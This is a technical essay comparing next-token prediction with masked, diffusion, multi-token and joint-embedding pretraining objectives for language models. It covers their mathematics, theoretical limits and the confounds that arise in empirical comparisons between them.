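# Does next-token prediction matter? Evidence from other pretraining objectives

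## The question and the training objectives compared

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of them, to minimise some quantity over an enormous body of raw text. That quantity is the pretraining objective. For most large language models, the objective is next-token prediction, which trains the network to give high probability to each word or word fragment given only the text before it. Later stages change the model considerably. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, objects to calling Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini simply next-token predictors, because developers go on to train such models to follow instructions. But these later stages build on next-token prediction, and many claims about what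 language models can or cannot understand start from it.

Some of these claims are deflationary. David Leslie, whom Keller and Eisenmann quote in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), concludes from the objective that language models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence" and so lack a capacity for meaning. Yann LeCun has a different objection. In a debate that The Decoder reported, he granted that predicting discrete tokens works for language, because a dictionary is finite, but argued that it breaks down on video, where nobody can write out a probability for everything that might happen next. He wants a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. In a talk covered by Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that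 present AI systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, finds the split between token predictors and world models too binary, and treats language models as a degenerate special case of world models.

Others think the objective hardly limits what a model learns. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". On this view, thoughts and feelings shape what people write, so a good enough predictor would have to infer them. The physicist Adam Brown, LeCun's opponent in the debate, compared next-token prediction to evolution, a simple rule with complicated products. Keller and Eisenmann develop the same comparison: survival and reproduction are simple goals, yet they gave rise to territorial defence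 and social bonds, which help achieve them, and a network may likewise acquire complex mechanisms because they help it predict.

Scott Alexander adds an example in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Anthropic researchers examined how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, a literal case of next-token prediction. They found that the network represents positions along the line as helices in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating them, a method that would be hard to guess from the training objective.

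All this is reason not to infer that a model is simple inside because its objective is simple, but the choice of objective may still matter. Alexander himself attributes the remaining differences between people and AIs partly to the particular prediction tasks that shaped each. As long as every capable language model had the same objective, nobody could separate its effect from the effects of the text or the size of the network. Models trained in other ways make a test possible. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built one, the eight-billion-parameter LLaDA, to find out whether the abilities of large language models depend on predicting left to right. They suspected that these abilities come mostly from fitting the overall distribution of text, while left-to-right prediction accounts for certain specific limits. Such a comparison is evidence about the objective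 only if the data, computation and other ingredients are close enough to equal.

### Five senses of "matters"

The dispute runs several questions together, and evidence on one of them may be worthless for another.

One question is what a model could represent in principle, with unlimited data and a network of any size. Only proofs really bear on this. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) offers a proof of a limit. It measures understanding by whether a trader could combine bets at a model's own probabilities into a guaranteed profit, and it claims that the objective has a defect that no amount of data or scale removes, only an added loss term that ties different contexts together. By contrast, the main theorem of *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) is that minimising next-token loss yields a model whose longer outputs are indistinguishable from the training text.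 The idea of the proof is that any test that could tell the two apart could be used to lower the loss further. Both results can hold, since agreement with the training text is a different property from agreement among a model's own probabilities.

An objective might permit an ability in principle but take far too long to instil it, so what a model learns from a given amount of data and computation is a separate question. Training runs that differ only in the objective provide evidence on this question. A common measure is the compute multiple, which is how many times more training computation one kind of model needs to reach the same loss as another. A multiple that stays well above one across training budgets and recipes would be evidence that the objective matters, while a multiple that is close to one, or that shrinks whenever someone improves a detail of the recipe, would be evidence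 against this.

The training objective may also cause characteristic errors. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025) argue in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* that many of language models' core weaknesses, including the build-up of small mistakes over a long output, are "downstream of the NTP objective". An error that disappears when researchers change the objective but keep the same data would be strong evidence for this. If the error also appears under other objectives, or if rewriting some of the training text fixes it, the objective is probably not the cause.

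Two models can also give the same answers but work differently inside. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that we can infer little from the training objective about how a model fulfils its task. *NITP* (2026) claims more specifically that next-token loss leaves much of the geometry of a model's internal states unconstrained, as long as the model predicts the next token correctly. To show that the objective matters in this sense, researchers would need to find internal differences between models trained on different objectives that recur across training runs and affect the models' behavior when altered. If the models converged on the same internal arrangement despite their different objectives, that would be evidence against it.

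Whether the system understands anything at all is the hardest question to pin down, because people mean different things by "understands". Keller and Eisenmann describe a framework by Huili Chen and colleagues that separates accounts of understanding based on abilities from accounts based on internal models. A machine may therefore understand by the first standard but not by the second. Evidence about errors or internals still applies on either account. But some philosophers argue that text supplies only form, never meaning, and a new objective affects such an argument only if one of its premises mentions next-token prediction.

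### Tokens, losses, representations and attention

A token is the unit of text that a model handles, often a word or part of one. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a tokeniser cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and revises that vector over many layers. The vector at any stage is called a representation. In another of their examples, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. At the last layer, the network converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

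The loss is the number training tries to reduce. For token prediction, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is one half, and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. Perplexity, which researchers often report, is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better for both.

Vectors at different positions exchange information through attention. Under causal attention, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, while under bidirectional attention it draws on the whole input. The choice between them is related to the training objective. With causal attention, a network can make a prediction at every position of a document in a single pass, using the true earlier tokens as context (a practice called teacher forcing), because no position has access to the token it must predict.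 Bidirectional attention would expose that token, so objectives that use it must first hide part of the input. Comparisons of next-token prediction with masked prediction are therefore usually comparisons of two attention patterns as well.

### One sentence under six objectives

The example sentence "She dropped the glass and it broke." has eight tokens if each word and the full stop count as one. An empty box stands for a hidden token.

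| Objective | Example of an input | What the model must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | She dropped the glass and it | broke |
| Masked language modelling | She □ the glass and it broke . | dropped |
| Masked diffusion | □ □ the glass □ it □ . | She, dropped, and, broke |
| Block diffusion, blocks of four | She dropped the glass / and □ □ . | it, broke |
| Multi-token prediction, three ahead | She dropped the glass | and, it, broke |
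| Joint-embedding prediction | She dropped the glass □ □ □ . | the vectors for "and it broke" |

**Next-token prediction.** Write the tokens as $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the tokens before position $i$ as $x_{<i}$, and the model's probabilities as $p_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i}).$$

The loss adds up, from left to right, the negative log-probability that the model gives to each token based on the tokens before it. By the chain rule of probability, the product of these conditional probabilities is the probability of the whole text, so the loss is exactly the text's negative log-likelihood. In the example, "broke" comes after "dropped", so the model has to predict the breaking from the dropping, never the reverse.

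**Masked language modelling.** This is the objective that BERT, a language model from Google, made popular. Training hides a random set $M$ of positions, a fixed share of the text, and the model fills them in from what remains on both sides:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}=-\sum_{i\in M}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{\setminus M}).$$

*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) treats masked-token prediction and next-token prediction as one task with two definitions of context. The formulas fit that description, but unlike the next-token sum, the masked sum is not the log-probability of any sentence and gives no procedure for generating text from scratch. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models*, accordingly describe masked language models as unsuited to open-ended generation without substantial changes.

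**Masked diffusion.** The repair is to vary the share of hidden tokens. For each training text, draw a masking rate $t$ evenly between 0 and 1, hide each token independently with probability $t$, and call the result $x_t$. The loss, in the form that Nie and colleagues use for LLaDA, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MD}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i:\,x_t^i\ \text{hidden}}-\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_t)\right]\;\ge\;-\log p_\theta(x).$$

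Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over random rates and random maskings. A rate of $t$ hides about $tn$ tokens, so lightly masked texts contribute few terms to the sum. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) explains that the weight $1/t$ offsets this. Because training covers every rate up to 1, the model also learns to predict tokens when the whole text is masked. It can then generate text by filling in some tokens, feeding the result back in and repeating.

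The inequality is easiest to check on a text of two tokens, "it broke". The mask covers both with probability $t^2$, which the weight turns into $t$. It covers only "it" with probability $t(1-t)$, which becomes $1-t$, and the same goes for "broke". Averaged over all rates, each of these factors is one half, so the loss comes to

$$\tfrac12\big[-\log p(\text{it})-\log p(\text{broke}\mid\text{it})\big]+\tfrac12\big[-\log p(\text{broke})-\log p(\text{it}\mid\text{broke})\big].$$

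The first bracket is the negative log-probability of the text when the model writes it left to right, and the second is the same quantity when the model writes it right to left. For longer texts, the loss is likewise the average negative log-probability over all orders in which the tokens could be revealed. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) set out this interpretation in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. If the model reveals tokens in random order, the probability it actually assigns to the text is the average of the probabilities along those orders. The negative logarithm of an average is never larger than the average of the negative logarithms, so the loss is never lower than the text's true negative log-probability, and the two are equal when every order gives the text the same probability.

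This quantity is the likelihood bound, also called the ELBO (evidence lower bound) because it is a lower bound when its sign is reversed. Reported losses for diffusion models are usually this bound, while those for next-token models are exact. Wang and colleagues point out that in practice a diffusion model picks its order by confidence, so the bound scores it on random orders that it never uses. They also train their own models without the $1/t$ weight because the unweighted loss is less noisy, so the formula the optimiser works on can differ from the one that defines the family of models.

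**Block diffusion.** Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Block Diffusion*, cut the text into $B$ consecutive blocks, run left to right over the blocks, and apply masked diffusion inside each one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BD}}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_t^b}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in b:\,x_t^i\ \text{hidden}}-\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_t^{b},x^{<b})\right].$$

Here $x_t^b$ is the partly masked block and $x^{<b}$ is the clean text before it. Attention is bidirectional within a block and causal between blocks. The objective is plain masked diffusion when one block spans the whole text, and next-token prediction when each block is a single token. In the single-token case, the $1/t$ weight on the loss cancels the probability $t$ that the token is masked.

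They cancel only on average, however, and Arriola and colleagues found that this worsened results. On LM1B, a standard text corpus, a next-token model had a perplexity of 22.88, while their single-token block model had a perplexity of at most 25.56. The mask covered on average only half the tokens in a batch, so each update was based on half as many predictions and was noisier. When they masked every token, the gap closed completely. The two objectives rewarded exactly the same thing, so a difference in results does not always reflect a difference in what objectives reward.

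**Multi-token prediction.** Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, keep causal attention and ask for the next $K$ tokens at every position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MTP}}=-\sum_{i}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_\theta(x_{i+k}\mid x_{\le i}).$$

A shared network, the trunk, computes one representation of the text so far, and $K$ separate output heads each predict one future token from it. The term for $k=1$ is ordinary next-token prediction. The heads work in parallel, so after "She dropped the glass" the third head must give probability to "broke" without the words "and it" in its input. Gloeckle and colleagues want this because they think that teacher forcing, which always supplies the true text up to the previous word, lets a model rely on local patterns and neglect the few hard decisions on which the rest of the text depends.

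**Joint-embedding prediction.** The most radical departure drops tokens as the target. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the representation of hidden data. It has three parts: an encoder $f_\theta$ that processes the visible part of the input, a predictor $g_\phi$, and a target encoder $f_{\bar\theta}$ that processes the full input. A typical loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JEPA}}=\sum_{i\in M}\Big\|\,g_\phi\big(f_\theta(x_{\setminus M}),i\big)-\mathrm{sg}\big[f_{\bar\theta}(x)_i\big]\Big\|^2,\qquad \bar\theta\leftarrow m\,\bar\theta+(1-m)\,\theta .$$

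The loss is the squared distance between the predicted vector and the target vector at each hidden position. The second formula makes the target encoder a slow-moving average of the first encoder, with $m$ just below 1. The stop-gradient, $\mathrm{sg}$, makes the optimiser treat the target as fixed and change only the prediction. In practice, the slow average and the stop-gradient make collapse less likely. Collapse is when the encoders give nearly the same vector to every input, so the loss falls to zero although the model has learned nothing. Neither device rules it out, because a collapsed model would still have a perfect loss. Dieleman describes the same hazard in *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026), where a model that removes noise from token vectors can lower its loss by making all the vectors equal. Token targets avoid this problem because they come from the data and the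 model cannot change them.

The case for taking this risk goes back to a 2022 paper by LeCun. As *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) summarises it, objectives that reconstruct the data force a model to spend capacity on irrelevant low-level detail. Suppose a model gives most of its probability to "shattered" where the text has "broke". Token loss fully penalises the low probability on "broke", whereas a JEPA whose encoder places the two words close together would have a very small loss. The potential gain is less obvious for text than for images, where most pixels are noise for most purposes, because a word is already an abstraction that some writer chose. A JEPA also assigns no probabilities to text and cannot write any without an added decoder, so it cannot be ranked against the other five on a common loss.

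### Three distinctions

The training objective shapes a model's parameters, and a separate generation procedure then turns the trained model's predictions into text. The same model can be used with several procedures. Nie and colleagues, for example, let LLaDA fill in its most confident tokens first, wherever they fall, and also run it over blocks from left to right. A multi-token model can discard its extra heads and write one token at a time, left to right, like any autoregressive model. Wyatt and colleagues blur this distinction in their list of failings attributed to next-token prediction. Always choosing the likeliest next token and being unable to revise earlier words are both features of the generation procedure, and miscounting the letters in "strawberry" has more to do with how the tokeniser cuts up words. They also report that hidden layers represent concepts larger than a token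 and encode information about words several steps ahead, and they suggest that the bottleneck may lie in having to express ideas one fragment at a time.

A new objective can replace next-token prediction or be added to it. Masked diffusion replaces it, while multi-token prediction is normally an auxiliary objective. *NITP* adds a term that has the model predict a vector representing the next token's meaning, and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds one that has it predict its own next hidden state. With an auxiliary objective, the optimiser minimises a weighted sum, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added term. If the sum works better than next-token prediction alone, then next-token prediction was leaving something unlearned at that scale. This does not show that next-token prediction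 is unnecessary, because the new term might teach very little on its own.

Finally, some diffusion models are native, meaning they were trained from scratch by diffusion, and others were converted from next-token models. LLaDA is native, and its developers trained it by masked diffusion on 2.3 trillion tokens. Dream began as Qwen2.5 7B, a next-token model, and according to Li and colleagues its developers then retrained it on 580 billion tokens. Conversion is popular because it saves a great deal of computation, but it makes the effects of each objective hard to separate, since any of Dream's knowledge about the world may come from its next-token training. A converted model can show that an ability survives a change of objective, but showing that the ability did not need next-token prediction requires a native model.

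## What the mathematics says each objective can learn

In principle, next-token prediction can represent any distribution over text. By the definition of conditional probability, the probability of two tokens is the probability of one of them times the probability of the other given the first. Splitting off one token at a time from the left gives

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)\,p(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)\cdots p(x_n\mid x_{<n}).$$

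The probability of a text equals the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. This is the chain rule, and it holds for any distribution. The average next-token loss equals the entropy of the text, which no model can reduce, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the model's distribution equals the true one. An ideal learner therefore recovers the true distribution exactly.

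That includes dependencies that run backwards, although extracting this information from a next-token model may take a lot of computation. To find the missing word in "She □ the glass and it broke," one can try every word in the gap, take the model's probability for each completed sentence and rescale the results to sum to one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this takes 50,000 evaluations for one gap and 2.5 billion for two. A masked model fills one gap in a single pass.

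The chain rule of probability works in any order. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) illustrates this with the 81 one-digit multiplications, written in the form 3 × 4 = 12. From left to right, each factor adds ln 9, or about 2.2 nats (the unit of loss under the natural logarithm), to the loss, and the product adds nothing. From right to left, the final 2 adds 1.91 nats because 12 of the 81 products end in 2. The 1 then adds 1.10, the 4 adds 1.39, and the 3 adds nothing. Both totals are ln 81, about 4.4 nats.

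### Why masked diffusion has the same ideal solution

Masked diffusion averages over all such orders. The two-token calculation in the previous section extends to any length, by an argument that *DUEL* (2026) also uses. Take a text of $n$ tokens, a set $S$ of $k$ visible positions and one hidden position $i$. Masking at rate $t$ leaves exactly $S$ visible with probability $t^{n-k}(1-t)^k$. After the $1/t$ weight and the average over rates, the term $-\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_S)$ enters the loss with weight

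$$\int_0^1 t^{\,n-k-1}(1-t)^k\,dt=\frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!}.$$

Of the $n!$ possible orders of the $n$ positions, $k!\,(n-k-1)!$ put the members of $S$ first and $i$ immediately after them, so the term has the same weight in the average over random orders. *Set Diffusion* (2026) credits this equivalence to Hoogeboom and colleagues (2021) and Ou and colleagues (2024).

Whatever order a model predicts tokens in, its expected loss is at least the entropy of the text, and equals the entropy only if every conditional distribution in that order is correct. The loss averaged over orders therefore has the same minimum as the next-token loss, and an ideal learner trained on either recovers the same joint distribution. An ideal learner gains nothing from multi-token prediction, because the joint distribution already determines the distribution of a token three places ahead. In joint-embedding prediction,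 however, the best prediction under a squared-distance loss is the average of the possible target vectors, which generally does not determine a distribution.

### Some conditionals are much harder than others

An ideal learner has unlimited data and parameters, and unlimited computation for each prediction. A real network is limited in all three, so it matters which conditional distributions it is trained to predict. For example, the text "61 53 3233" consists of two primes and their product, with each number as a single token.

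| Order of prediction | Arithmetic needed |
|---|---|
| Both primes, then 3233 | Multiply 61 by 53 |
| One prime, then 3233, then the other prime | Divide 3233 by the known prime |
| 3233, then the two primes | Factor 3233, then divide |

Left-to-right training requires only multiplication. Of the six possible orders, two fall in each row of the table, so training on random orders requires division and factoring as well. Suppose the text draws its primes at random from a list of 1,000. An ideal predictor given 3233 only has to guess which factor comes first, so its loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A model that cannot factor and gives every prime an equal chance has a loss of 6.9 nats. A network could memorise the products of 1,000 primes, but with long primes it would have to factor them. Papadopoulos and colleagues construct a simple artificial dataset on which forward and backward losses differ,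 although the entropy is the same in both directions, and they relate the difference to the hardness of factoring.

A model that did learn to predict the primes from their product would have an ability that left-to-right training on this text never rewards. Training on random orders is harder than training left to right, but it rewards a wider range of abilities.

In ordinary prose, the direction of prediction makes only a small difference to a model's loss. With a 405-million-parameter GPT-2 model, Papadopoulos and colleagues measured an English loss of 2.88 forwards and 2.902 backwards, a difference of 0.76%. In French the difference was 2.65%. The difference grew with context length. A small difference in loss may not matter for a given task. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), GPT-2 models trained backwards on neuroscience papers had higher perplexity than forward models but did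 about as well on a test of neuroscience knowledge.

Random orders depart much further from reading order than a simple reversal does. Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, point out that a next-token model learns $L$ kinds of prediction for a text of length $L$, one per position, while the number for a masked diffusion model grows exponentially with $L$. They prove that some of the extra predictions can be intractable even for simple data. In one of their examples, a text lists the colours of the nodes in a network and then reports which pairs of nodes differ in colour. Anyone who knows the colours can fill in the reports, but Kim and colleagues show that, if a conjecture from statistical physics holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can recover the colours from only some of the reports for a range of masking rates.

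Kim and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in real text by training next-token models on documents whose positions they had shuffled by a fixed permutation. With the same amount of computation, random permutations gave higher losses than the original order, and permutations closer to the original order gave losses closer to its loss. All these orders have the same entropy, so the gap comes from what the network can learn. A trained masked diffusion model also had a lower loss when they scored it left to right (3.171) than in random order (3.245). Still, it did not do much worse than models trained on only one shuffled order, which Kim and colleagues attribute to training on each prediction task helping with the others.

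Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* that training on random prediction orders acts as data augmentation, because every pass over the same text presents new prediction problems. On their account, random orders require more computation but let a model learn more from scarce data.

A model that can predict in any order may also be able to avoid its hard conditionals when it generates. Kim and colleagues trained a masked diffusion model with six million parameters on Sudoku. It solved 6.88% of puzzles when it filled the cells in random order. Without further training, it solved 89.49% when at each step it filled the cell with the largest gap in probability between the two most likely digits. A next-token model seven times the size solved 9.73% without information about the order, but 87.18% when its training data presented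 the cells in a solvable order. Most of the difference between the two kinds of model therefore came from the order, not from masking itself. But the masked model didn't need anyone to supply the order. It also did better on puzzles harder than those in training, solving 49.88% against 32.57% for the next-token model that had learned the order.

### What parallel generation gives up

The equivalence with random orders assumes that a diffusion model reveals one token at a time. Much of the commercial appeal of diffusion models is that they can reveal several at once, but even a perfect model then makes errors. *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* (2025) gives an example with 100 texts that differ in their first two tokens: 34 begin AB, 21 begin AB′, 35 begin A′B and 10 begin A′B′. With both positions hidden, a perfect model gives A a probability of 0.55 and B a probability of 0.69. Choosing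 the most likely token at each position produces AB, although A′B is the most common pair. Sampling the two tokens independently produces A′B′ about 14% of the time instead of 10%. Sampling gives the right frequencies if the model fills one position and then recomputes the probabilities for the other before filling it.

How much this matters depends on what counts as an error. *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (Feng, Geng and colleagues, 2025) proves that for n-gram languages, in which each token depends only on the few before it, a well-trained masked diffusion model can reach nearly optimal perplexity in a number of steps that does not grow with the length of the text. The paper also constructs a language with hidden states and a vocabulary of 16 for which the number of steps must grow in proportion to length, or more than half of the generated sequences will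 be impossible in that language. In experiments on small artificial languages, diffusion models needed about 64 steps to match the perplexity of next-token models. When whole sequences were checked for errors, the diffusion models still produced some incorrect sequences with 2,048 steps, while next-token models with the same architecture produced none.

Parallel generation therefore works better for fluent text than for a chain of reasoning in which one wrong step makes the answer wrong. But this limit comes from the generation procedure, and slower decoding mostly removes it. The errors that remained at 2,048 steps may reflect what the diffusion models had failed to learn.

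### Whether the conditionals agree

Suppose a masked model gives "it" a probability of 0.5 and then, given "it", gives "broke" a probability of 0.4, for a product of 0.20. In the opposite order, the model gives "broke" 0.3 and then, given "broke", gives "it" 0.9, for a product of 0.27. No joint distribution fits both. The architecture allows this inconsistency because a masked model specifies more probabilities than are needed to determine a joint distribution.

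Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, count free probabilities to show why a masked model's predictions can contradict each other. A joint distribution over $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$ has $V^L-1$ free probabilities, exactly as many as a next-token model specifies. Predicting one hidden token from all the others requires $L(V^L-V^{L-1})$. For two tokens and a vocabulary of two words, the joint distribution and the next-token conditionals each have three free probabilities. The masked conditionals have four, plus two more if the model also predicts from a fully masked text. A next-token model's left-to-right conditionals are therefore consistent even before training, so their consistency is not evidence that the model has learned anything.

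An ideal masked learner would be consistent too. In *Path-Dependent Denoising*, Jeonseong Kim (2026) proves this and attributes inconsistency in real models to limited capacity, incomplete coverage of masking patterns and imperfect optimisation. Measurements suggest that this inconsistency is substantial. Young and colleagues tested UL2-20B, a Google model trained with several masking schemes, on the multiple-choice questions of the MMLU benchmark. On average, two ways of masking the same question led to different answers 14% of the time. For RoBERTa, a BERT-style model, they calculated one conditional probability from seven related ones and compared it with the model's direct estimate. The two typically differed by a factor of more than two.

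Large diffusion models also have this problem. Yao (2026), in *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, scored 1,000 passages with LLaDA-2.1-mini, a later relative of LLaDA, and changed only the order in which the model revealed the tokens. The average log-probability ranged from −3.00 nats per token in left-to-right order to −3.49 in an order that always revealed the least expected correct token next. The second order is deliberately unfavorable, but a consistent model would give each passage the same probability in any order. The difference of 0.49 nats is equivalent to a factor of about 1.6 in the probability of each token, on average.

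*CONTESTS* (Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend, 2024) had 18 models fill in pairs of adjacent words in both orders and compared the joint probabilities. On recent news articles, 16 of the models were significantly inconsistent, and on Wikipedia text all 18 were. The discrepancies were larger in the autoregressive models than in the masked ones. This need not contradict the counting argument, because the study got the autoregressive models' probabilities by prompting them with instructions to fill in a blank. The chain rule makes a model's successive next-token predictions for one text consistent with each other, but not its answers to two differently worded prompts. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* proposes adding a loss term to reduce this inconsistency. The tests also used more than 10,000 word pairs for most models, so even a slight bias could be statistically significant.

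### Do errors compound?

LeCun's best-known argument against autoregressive models is that their long outputs are likely to contain errors. As *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) presents it, if each token has a probability $e$ of being wrong, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. With $e=0.01$ and $n=500$, only 0.66% of answers would be correct.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the risk is the same at every token, and that no error is recoverable. The chain rule gives a version without the first two assumptions, the product of $(1-e_i)$, where $e_i$ is the chance of a mistake at token $i$ given that everything before it is right. Next-token training does not force these risks to be equal. If only ten of the 500 tokens involve a real decision, with a 1% risk each, and the rest are practically certain, about 90% of answers contain no mistakes. *Beyond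 Exponential Decay* also argues that the formula is loose when errors are dependent, and it separates tokens by how much they depend on distant context.

Allowing the model to correct its mistakes changes the result even more. Suppose that a model makes a mistake with probability 0.01 at each token and, after a mistake, has a 0.1 chance per token of correcting it. As answers get longer, the share in error levels off at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.1), or about 9%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows that the exponential decay comes from treating every mistake as final.

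Dependence between errors can also make accuracy fall faster than LeCun's formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found this when it tested models on long, repetitive tasks with a single correct output, where earlier steps raised the error rate at later ones. One possible reason is teacher forcing, which gives a model no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) derives bounds for this effect, in which the total expected error grows in proportion to length if mistakes do not cause further mistakes, and up to the square of the length in the worst case. Compounding is therefore a real risk, but its size has to be measured. The next-token models that Feng and colleagues trained generated sequences of up to 512 tokens in their artificial languages without producing an invalid sequence, which would be practically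 impossible at a 1% error rate per token.

The argument also applies to masked diffusion models, whose visible tokens come from true text in training but are the model's own guesses in generation. Yao analyses greedy decoding in any order as a series of choices that must all succeed, so one uncertain step can ruin an otherwise confident sequence. A diffusion model that can revise its earlier tokens may recover from an error, as may an autoregressive model that writes a correction later. For both kinds of model, the formula describes the generated text and does not limit what the network represents while reading. A model that only scores or classifies text generates no text in which errors could build up.

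## What has to be held equal for a fair comparison

An ideal learner would learn the same distribution over text from next-token prediction as from masked diffusion, so any difference between real models comes from what limited networks learn with limited data and computation. Only experiments can measure that difference, but in most published comparisons something else changes along with the objective, and its effect can be as large as the effect of the objective itself.

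### What changes along with the objective

Attention is the easiest difference to overlook. Prabhudesai and colleagues tried to isolate the order of prediction by keeping their other settings constant, but their next-token models used causal attention and their diffusion models used bidirectional attention. Either order or attention could therefore explain a difference in results. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (Xue, Xie and colleagues, 2025) separates the two with AO-GPT, a masked diffusion model that applies causal attention to tokens in shuffled order. With the same data and architecture, AO-GPT still learned more slowly at first than a left-to-right model, so attention can't be the whole explanation.

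Xue and colleagues also kept the diffusion objective and changed only the attention. The causal version had higher perplexity than the bidirectional one. A causal network's prediction depends on the order in which it receives the visible tokens, as well as which ones they are. For a text of ten tokens, a bidirectional model has 5,120 different predictions to learn, while a causal any-order model has nearly ten million. Averaging the causal model's predictions over several orderings of the same context closed the gap. Giving both objectives causal attention therefore biases the comparison against diffusion, because it makes the diffusion model's task harder.

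Full-scale models usually differ in their data too. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained iLLaDA, a successor to LLaDA, on 12 trillion tokens and compared it with Qwen2.5 7B, a next-token model trained on 18 trillion. The original LLaDA was trained on 2.3 trillion. LLaDA averaged 51.1 on eight benchmarks, iLLaDA 63.9 and Qwen2.5 63.3. More data and a better recipe closed the 12-point gap between LLaDA and Qwen2.5 without any change of objective, but someone who compared only those two models might have attributed the gap to the objective. This mismatch in data also affects comparisons of such models' internal representations.

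Losses per token are not comparable between models with different tokenisers. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, $e^{-60}$, but one tokeniser cuts it into 20 tokens and the other into 25. The losses are 3.0 and 2.4 nats per token, and the perplexities are about 20 and 11, although neither model predicts the passage better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens solves this.

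Settings that suit one objective may not suit another. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, examined this for weight decay, which shrinks a network's parameters during training and so discourages memorisation. They trained 257-million-parameter models on many passes over the same 100 million tokens. At the customary weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the next-token model 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the diffusion model's loss fell to 3.48 and the next-token model's to 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound and may overstate the true loss, so the last two numbers don't show which model is better, but most of the diffusion model's original advantage came from poor regularisation of the next-token model. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) also found that a weight decay of 0.1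 does not stop next-token models from overfitting.

Even this correction did not treat the two models equally. Xu and colleagues tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes for the next-token model, then gave the diffusion model the same weight decay and left its other settings at their defaults. But they reported the diffusion model's best loss at any point in training, and the next-token model's final loss. Wang and colleagues used one learning rate and one batch size for all the objectives and model sizes in their scaling study, and acknowledged that this can distort the results.

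Converted models cause a different error, in which the new objective gets credit for what the model learned under the old one. Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models*, tested five large diffusion models, three of which began as next-token models. The two that did not were LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5, which is LLaDA with further training on preferences between answers. Dream, one of the three converted models, was the best of the full-sequence models on most tasks, but diffusion accounted for only about 3% of its training tokens.

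Training after pretraining can also change scores substantially. On GSM8K, a grade-school maths benchmark, LLaDA scored 65.4% and LLaDA 1.5 scored 82.4%, although both had the same pretraining (part of the gain may come from different decoding settings). iLLaDA was slightly ahead of Qwen2.5 before instruction training but ten points behind afterwards, 67.1 to 77.1. Nie, Min and colleagues attribute most of this gap to reinforcement learning, which Qwen2.5 had and iLLaDA did not. They did not test that explanation, and until someone does, the gap between the finished assistants is poor evidence about pretraining.

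### Counting predictions and computation

A sequence of 2,048 tokens gives a next-token model 2,047 predictions to learn from, since the first token has nothing before it. Masked language modelling at the usual 15% masking rate gives about 307. Masked diffusion gives about 1,024 on average, though the number for a given sequence can range from almost none to all 2,048.

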